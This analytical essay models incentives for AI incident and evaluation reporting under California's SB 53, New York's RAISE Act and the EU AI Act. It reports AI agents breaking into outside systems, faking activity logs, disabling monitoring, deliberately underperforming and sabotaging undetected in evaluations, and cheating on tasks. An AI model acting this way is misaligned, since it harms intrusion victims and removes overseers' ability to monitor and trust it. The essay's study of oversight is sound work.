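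The two-tier design also limits the damage from defensive filing. If the plants sent a notice for every event that didn't need a full report, the notices would carry no information, but the regulator could still pick out the 50 full reports. It would uncover 36 serious events, the same number as with the high trigger alone, and the only loss would be the time spent on notices.

A plant with strong evidence may try to send only a notice, hoping for less scrutiny. The regulator therefore needs the power to demand a full report after any notice, and it can check a random sample of notices. If it checked 50 of the 150 notices, it would expect to find 15 serious events. If it had no notices and checked 50 of the 950 events without a full report, it would expect to find about three. A plant that has sent a notice also can't claim later that it had no evidence, just as a company that has registered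 a drug trial can't.

Plants will send frank notices only if the consequences are mild. If each notice led to a costly investigation or bad publicity, r would be almost as high for a notice as for a full report, and plants would start arguing about the low trigger too. Keeping notices confidential would help, as would a rule that sending one is not an admission of fault.

European aviation law already requires reporting in stages. An airline must pass on a reportable event within 72 hours of learning of it. If its own analysis then finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and normally complete the analysis within three months. The early notice lets the authority act before the airline fully understands what happened, and the authority can also require the airline to preserve the evidence. Early notice and preservation would be useful for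 AI agents as well. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but that someone may tamper with an agent so gradually that the logs are gone before anyone notices.

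## Incident reports by AI developers

Laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are new, and most require a report only after serious harm. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties, one for the most capable general-purpose models and one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring.

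The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
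- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs. The table compares the California duty with those in New York and the EU.

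| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of the four kinds of incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
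| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Set by national law |

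New York's duty to report begins earlier than California's because of its "reasonable belief" standard, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that only suspects an incident can keep investigating, and one that never investigates may not discover an incident at all.

The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An event that falls below California's reporting threshold is therefore likely to fall below Illinois's as well. KPMG, the accounting firm, lists the state's emergency management agency as the law's administrator, in consultation with the Attorney General.

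The EU's trigger is lower in one respect, because a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property or the environment, with no minimum sum. The term also covers death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### A break-in below the threshold

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of the California law. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

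Three of the four triggers clearly did not apply, since no one reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The deception trigger is harder to rule out. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking skill, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, in a test that was not designed to bring it out. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

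A shorter deadline would probably have made little difference. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the earliest actions that Hugging Face recovered date from July 9, so OpenAI's announcement came within 12 days of them. However, Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the break-in had been reportable, the parties could have argued over whether OpenAI "discovered" it when it first detected irregular activity or when it traced the attack to its own agents.

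### How other incidents came to light

The other incidents that became public in 2026 did so by several routes, none of which depended on a report under SB 53.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | The victim disclosed it, and OpenAI then identified its own models |
| Anthropic's Claude models enter three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in July |
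| Meta's systems gain unauthorised access to outside systems | Meta disclosed it |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| Further losses of control in OpenAI's tests | OpenAI gave the Attorney General a total, which the state published in its November lawsuit |

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents that California law did not require them to report. This is evidence that developers sometimes find disclosure worthwhile without a fine, but it doesn't show how often. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges 27 public incidents and more than 80 in all, though not all of these were necessarily successful attacks. If both counts are right and cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the larger count is higher than the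 number outside researchers had found on their own.

When other developers report no incidents, it is hard to tell whether they had any. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI might have had similar incidents without revealing them, and Meta later disclosed some. Suppose 80 of 100 developers have had an incident, but only half of those noticed it. Even if all that noticed disclosed it, 60 developers would remain silent, and 40 of them would have had an incident. If better monitoring meant that 95% noticed, 24 would remain silent, and 4 of them would have had an incident. Honest developers can report only the incidents they detect, so requiring them to report achieves little unless they are also required to monitor.

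NPR reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A developer that monitors its agents less closely finds fewer incidents to report, so it will look better than a more careful developer if the public compares them by the number of incidents they disclose.

### What a $1 million fine can secure

The truthfulness condition, r ≤ a × d × F, holds when the developer's cost of reporting (r) is at most the chance of exposure (a × d) times the fine (F). In California, a court sets the fine according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

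The chance of exposure is hard to estimate because SB 53 provides for no routine audits of incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

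A developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine in about 14 minutes. But the truthfulness condition depends on how much a report would cost the developer. If a report leads to questions that delay a new model, and that model would have added a tenth to the developer's revenue, each day of delay costs $10 million in sales.

| Effect of the report | Cost of reporting (r) | Fine needed if exposure is certain | Fine needed if the chance of exposure is 10% |
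|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal time only | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| One day's delay | $10 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Thirty days' delay | $300 million | $300 million | $3 billion |

At a 10% chance of exposure, California's maximum fine is just enough if the developer's only reporting costs are staff and legal time. If reporting delays the model by a day, the fine would have to be 100 times larger. These figures overstate the cost of delay if some customers buy later. But even if the developer permanently lost only a tenth of the sales, a day's delay would cost $1 million, and the fine would be enough only if exposure and the maximum penalty were both certain.

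If each hidden incident counts as a separate violation, a developer that conceals ten reportable incidents risks ten fines but also avoids the cost of ten reports, so the comparison between fine and cost is the same as for one incident. SB 53 requires smaller developers of frontier models to report too, but its civil fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which would be about $1.1 billion for this developer. With a 10% chance of exposure, that would offset about 11 days of delay. An actual fine could be much smaller, so 11 days is the most the rule could offset at that chance of exposure.

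How much a developer loses by reporting, r, also depends on the state. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which lowers r, but officials may still pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or state agencies. A recently proposed power to shut down dangerous models could raise r far more than confidentiality lowers it. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If developers trust that limit, a developer that reports an incident and contains the model has less to fear than one that does nothing.

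### Victims, employees and lawsuits

The fine is only part of what a silent developer risks. If outsiders discover the incident, the developer may also lose customers and face lawsuits. Reporting then pays if

r ≤ a × d × F + (chance that outsiders find out) × (extra loss if they do).

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million and the expected fine for silence is $100,000. If a victim has a 50% chance of noticing the incident and tracing it to the developer, an extra loss of about $20 million upon discovery is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the incident stays inside the developer's own network and the chance of discovery is 5%, that loss has to be about $200 million. Outside pressure is therefore weakest for incidents without an outside victim, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it.

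Developers sometimes disclose such incidents. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside a test, so it might fall under SB 53's deception trigger if the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI also filed one with the state.

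Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a company whose systems an agent has entered does not have to wait for the developer to report it. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. A victim also may not know which developer's agent was responsible; Hugging Face did not know at first.

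Employees are more likely to know about an incident. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This threshold is usually lower than the one for the developer's own reports, because the danger need not have caused any harm. But an employee who reported the Hugging Face break-in would have had to connect it with a catastrophic risk to be protected, since the company did not break the law by not filing an incident report.

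The law also sets different standards of proof for the two sides in a retaliation case. An employee who was dismissed after speaking up has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If those standards mean probabilities of about 50% and 75%, a developer that can show only a 60% probability that it would have done so loses. This difference makes speaking up safer, but the only reward the law provides is that an employee who wins a lawsuit may recover legal fees.

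When many employees know about an incident, the chance that at least one will report it can be high even if each is unlikely to do so. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. If ten contractors also know and are equally willing, the chance rises to 60%. A developer can lower the chance to 14% by telling only five people, but that leaves fewer people to investigate the incident and prevent another.

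These protections differ between states. The Future of Privacy Forum says employee whistleblower protection is one feature that distinguishes SB 53 from the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential channels and protection for employees in Illinois. A legal right to speak may have little effect if staff fear for their careers. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, but no court has tested the allegation.

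The lawsuit shows that a developer can face legal action over incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover. California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make the company surrender profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state has named two defendants so far. The penalties would therefore total $400,000 for 80 violations and $1 billion for 200,000. The financial threat depends heavily on how a court counts violations and profits.

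Courts may also hold a developer liable for failing to report what its users do. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The developer's position here resembles that of a bank that suspects a customer, because the danger comes from a user whether or not the model malfunctioned.

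Lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's disclosures for its allegations. Other developers may conclude that openness helps their opponents in court, or that concealment makes a lawsuit worse. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the state had singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If competitors that stay silent avoid similar lawsuits, developers will have some reason to disclose less, whatever the merits of California's case.

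Outside groups can help enforce the law when developers publish enough for them to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards that OpenAI's published safety framework required. OpenAI disputes that reading of the framework (Fortune, 2026). The group could make the accusation because SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks. Incident reports are confidential, so the group has no comparable way to check whether any are missing.

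### Proposed changes to the trigger and deadline

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

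A duty to monitor would address the weakness of a reporting deadline that runs from discovery. Developers would be more likely to find incidents, and it would be harder for them to claim later that they had known nothing. But the state would receive this information only if there were also a duty to report. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Outsiders are also least likely to discover that kind of incident.

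On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked them how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. The recommendations, published on November 18, would widen incident reporting, shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

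The shorter deadline matters most while an incident is ongoing. If an agent has taken passwords from several companies, a notice after 48 hours could let them change the passwords before someone uses them again, while a notice after 15 days could come too late. But neither deadline helps if the event falls outside the trigger, so the Hugging Face case supports a wider trigger more strongly than a shorter deadline.

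These changes are still proposals in December 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as recommendations. Lawmakers could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

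California could adopt the two-tier arrangement, with a brief notice at a low threshold and a full report at a high one. Its existing form is already close to a brief notice. A developer must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as critical, and may amend the report later. The obstacle is the requirement to give reasons, because a developer that is unsure whether its incident was critical must argue that it was in order to report it. California could avoid this by letting developers report a possible incident without admitting that it meets the legal definition.

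Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed. If the total is very low, lawmakers won't be able to tell from the figure alone whether incidents are rare, fall below the reporting threshold or go unreported. Adding near misses would make the numbers more informative. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how to triage incident information among California's early choices.

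### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer that reports an incident from some of the consequences. SB 53 has a limited one that lets a developer meet the state reporting duty by following a federal rule that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as equivalent or stricter. This spares the developer from filing twice, but does not protect it from lawsuits over the reported incident. The statute also has no general ban on using an incident report as evidence against the developer.

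For example, suppose a lawsuit would cost a developer $500 million, and the chance of one is 20% if the developer stays silent and 60% if it reports. Reporting therefore adds $200 million to r. A rule that barred the state from using the report in court, but let it sue on evidence from other sources, might lower the chance after a report to 22%. Reporting would then add only $10 million.

Complete immunity would weaken deterrence, because the developer could escape an expected loss of $100 million by reporting. A safe harbour for AI incidents could instead follow Kaplow and Shavell by limiting fines without removing them, and by letting victims claim compensation. It would also need to exclude deliberate violations, as the protections for pilots do.

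A safe harbour can fail if it protects developers for reporting what the state already knows or would soon learn anyway. A developer that expects a newspaper to reveal an incident tomorrow could report it today and claim protection. The state could require the report to arrive before the developer learns of an investigation or press inquiry, but it would be hard to verify when the developer learned of it. It would be more practical to require the report within a fixed time after the developer's monitoring software records the incident. This would also protect a developer that reports promptly even if the victim speaks first.

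### Too many reports, and reports written by lawyers

A wider trigger could bring in so many reports that officials overlook the important ones. The number might be manageable at first. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 800 reports, far fewer than the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that American financial institutions filed in 2025. But the number could grow quickly as developers run more agents. The law would also have to define a single incident. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the July break-in, and requiring a report on each one would be useless.

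Penalties also affect the number of reports. Suppose a notice about a harmless event costs a developer $10,000 in staff time, while a report of a real incident delays a model by a day and costs $10 million. The expected penalty for concealment then has to be at least $10 million. At that level, the developer will send a notice about any event that has more than a 0.1% chance of being a real incident. If confidentiality and a safe harbour reduce the cost of reporting a real incident to $100,000, an expected penalty of $100,000 is enough, and the developer sends notices only when the chance is above 10%. Reducing the cost of reporting real incidents therefore also reduces unnecessary notices, whereas raising the penalty alone increases them.

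Another objection is that there is no agreed definition of a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, and compares the framework with a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. California could avoid part of the problem by listing events that leave a record, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or connecting to a system outside its test network. Developers would still argue about unusual cases, but they could not dismiss the listed ones as a matter of opinion.

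California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An employee falling for a fraudulent email may be serious for the company without revealing anything about its models. A list based on what a model or agent did would leave out such ordinary intrusions.

Lawyers can also weaken a report without making it false, by removing conclusions about the cause, describing an agent's conduct vaguely or limiting the period the report covers. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in access to an 18-day period, June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. With such a limited scope, their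 findings may be accurate and still leave out when OpenAI should have acted.

A 48-hour deadline leaves less time for lawyers to polish a report and for engineers to find out what happened. If developers fear penalties for early mistakes, they will probably write brief, noncommittal notices. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith offers some protection, and the state could also accept preliminary findings that the developer later corrects. It could require the developer to preserve the agents' logs from the moment it sends the notice, so that officials can compare a carefully worded report with what the agents did. SB 53 has no such rule for incident logs, though it requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years.

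## Evaluation reports by AI developers

AI developers report on what a model might do, as well as on incidents that have already happened. To do this they use tests called evaluations. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into well-protected computers, or whether it stays within its instructions when a task is hard. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. SB 53 makes some of this reporting compulsory. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the model's capabilities and limitations and the results of safety assessments.

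A drug company sends its trial results to an agency that can refuse the drug, but an AI developer in California needs no such approval, so it judges its own results by its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and top leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee.

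SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which gives rules like these some legal force. But a developer can rewrite its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was doing so. A revision may make the rules stricter, but a threshold that a developer can move after seeing its results is a weak commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of an earlier revision, also objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. A developer could therefore keep the same threshold and choose an easier test.

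### Proof of danger or proof of safety

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

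OpenAI introduced stricter controls before anyone had shown that Astra was at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model later found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Waiting for proof of danger would have delayed the stricter controls by up to 25 days. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in February, when it released the first model that it "treated as" High in hacking ability.

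Requiring proof of safety amounts to setting a low threshold for the probability of danger, which makes sense when missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a safe one. It also changes how strong a test a developer wants to run. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and safeguards would cost its developer $100 million in delays and lost sales. A weak test costs $1 million and detects a dangerous model 20% of the time, while a strong test costs $10 million and detects one 90% of the time. Neither test flags a safe model as dangerous. The table shows the developer's expected cost, including the test.

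| Rule | No test | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if a test shows danger | 0 | $7 million | $37 million |
| Safeguards unless a test brings the probability of danger below 0.1 | $100 million | $101 million | $37 million |

Under the first rule, a developer that cares only about these costs prefers not to test, and if it must test, it chooses the weak test. Under the second rule, it chooses the strong test, because a clean result from the weak test lowers the probability of danger only from 30% to about 26%, so the safeguards still apply. A clean result from the strong test lowers it to about 4%.

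The second rule rewards strong tests only if some test is strong enough to spare the developer the safeguards. If the best available test exposed 60% of dangerous models, a clean result would still leave about a 15% chance that the model was dangerous. The developer would have to adopt the safeguards whatever the test showed, so it would gain nothing by testing. A regulator could restore the incentive by relaxing the safeguards in steps as the evidence improves.

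Someone also has to judge how strong a test is. A developer that judges its own tests can run a weak one, call it thorough and declare that it has ruled out the danger. OpenAI made this judgement itself for Astra, and reached a conclusion that delayed the product. This is some evidence of good faith, but the admission was not entirely against the company's interest. OpenAI also offers its models to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems, and these customers can take a Critical rating as a sign that Astra is good at finding them.

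A developer that publicly understates a model's hacking ability to avoid safeguards also makes the model less attractive to some customers, which helps keep developers honest about hacking. Gigler's firm is in a similar position because it addresses investors and a competitor at once. A developer has no similar reason to be frank about a model's tendency to deceive its users or sabotage the developer's work, because no customer wants a model that does either.

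### How reliable a pass would have to be

Suppose a state did require approval, and a developer knew that its model was unfit. If the evaluation costs $10 million (C) and approval is worth $10 billion (R), the condition from drug trials, α × R ≤ C, allows at most one unfit model in 1,000 to pass (α = 0.1%). If 5% could pass, submitting an unfit model would bring in $500 million on average, fifty times the cost of the evaluation.

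The cost of training the model doesn't count towards C, because the developer has already spent that money, but the cost of delaying the release does. If the evaluation held up the release for three weeks at $10 million a day, C would be $220 million and α could be as high as 2.2%. The delay counts only if it comes before the developer learns the result and the developer can't avoid it by choosing a quicker test.

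Whether today's evaluations could reach 0.1% depends on the kind of error. More testing reduces errors that come from bad luck. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work. A model that misbehaved at random in one task out of 7,800 would have about a 0.1% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 54,000 tasks. OpenAI did see some misbehaviour, and its monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement but doesn't rule out danger.

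Adding tasks to an evaluation doesn't help if the model behaves differently in a test than in real use. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra generally breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if an unfit model has even a 1% chance of hiding its behaviour throughout an evaluation, α is at least 1%, ten times the limit in the example, no matter how many tasks the evaluation includes.

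The direct way to measure α would be to run the evaluation on models known to be unfit and count how many pass. If 30 such models were tested and none passed, a regulator could be 95% confident only that α was below about 10%. To be equally confident that α was below 0.1%, the regulator would need to test about 3,000 unfit models and see all of them fail. The regulator would also have to assume that the next unfit model resembled the ones tested.

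Test results can also be misleading if the model has seen the questions before, and the direction of the error depends on the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Having seen a test of hacking ability may make a model look more dangerous than it is, causing a false alarm. But if the test measures whether the model obeys safety rules, the model may do well and still be unsafe in unfamiliar situations, so evaluators may miss the danger.

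Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, it had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's refusal rate alone could not justify release, because an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed, because their attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses software that screens requests and watches for suspicious accounts.

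In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation, but weaker evidence about other situations, since OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in and may have trained Astra with similar failures in mind.

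### Fees and bonds

If nobody can build a test with an α of 0.1%, a state could instead increase what the developer of an unfit model stands to lose. Suppose the best evaluation passes 5% of unfit models and 80% of sound ones. The next table compares three payments, each just large enough to deter a developer that knows its model is unfit. A bond is a deposit that the developer gets back if it meets the conditions.

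| Payment | Amount | Expected cost for a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for every evaluation | $490 million | $490 million |
| Bond, lost if the model fails | $516 million | $103 million |
| Bond, lost if an approved model proves dangerous | $9.8 billion | 0 |

The third bond has to be so large because an unfit developer risks losing it only in the 5% of cases where its model passes. If the state discovered only half of the dangerous models it approved, the bond would have to be $19.6 billion, almost twice what approval is worth. The table also leaves out the cost of tying up the money, which could keep small companies from applying.

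The second bond is much cheaper than the fee for developers of sound models, but it gives every developer a reason to prefer an easy evaluation, so an outside evaluator would need to choose the tests. The third bond relies less on the test and more on finding out what an approved model does later, which may be too late for a danger that could kill many people. A state would probably combine a smaller payment with several independent tests. Tests that share a weakness, such as being recognisable to the model as tests, would add less protection than the same number of tests without a shared weakness. Where a model must meet several requirements, Singh and colleagues' result on mixtures limits what any payment scheme can achieve.

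### Choosing which result to report

Developers also decide which versions of a model to test and which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

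A single model can also get very different scores on the same test. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Publishing both scores let readers see how much the harness mattered, whereas a self-interested reporter could have published only one.

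A developer advertising its model would prefer to report 99.9%, while one trying to show that its model was too weak to be dangerous would prefer 62.7%. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every model uses it. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker will look for the setup that works best. A reporting standard could therefore require developers to base claims about danger on the best setup they have found.

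Evaluators also choose how to score runs in which a model cheats. METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on different ways of scoring the runs in which it cheated, and cautioned that the figures were not robust. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, gets credit for another 20 by cheating, and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. All three figures are accurate, so a reporter could publish any of them without altering the records.

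OpenAI discloses some choices of this kind. It notes that it measured Astra's ability to build attacks using a version with special access for security work, not the default one. Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) also includes a dated list of changes. In an entry from September 22, OpenAI reports that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and had added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can use such a list to notice changes made after release, but not to discover tests that the developer never mentioned.

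Developers could register their evaluations before running them, as drug companies register trials. Each entry would have to specify the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating will be treated. However, evaluations are easier to repeat in secret than drug trials because they need no patients or hospitals. Someone with access to the developer's records would therefore have to check the register.

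### What outside evaluators can check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders should examine a developer's confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They note that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the best of current practice, auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

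A first-level audit therefore changes who writes the report but leaves much of the evidence in the developer's hands. An auditor that sees only the nine reassuring tests will write an honest but misleading report. To do better, it would need access to the model, training records, internal governance documents and staff. Audits also go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

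An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to report on it leniently. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an unfavourable report makes losing the contract 30 percentage points more likely, writing it costs the evaluator $3 million in expected profit.

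### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the results

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, although CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a voluntary framework.

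The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an approved auditor to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still respond to an unfavourable one by hiring someone else next time, which can have much the same effect. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that bill forbids auditors to seek a job with a company while auditing it, or to take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement.

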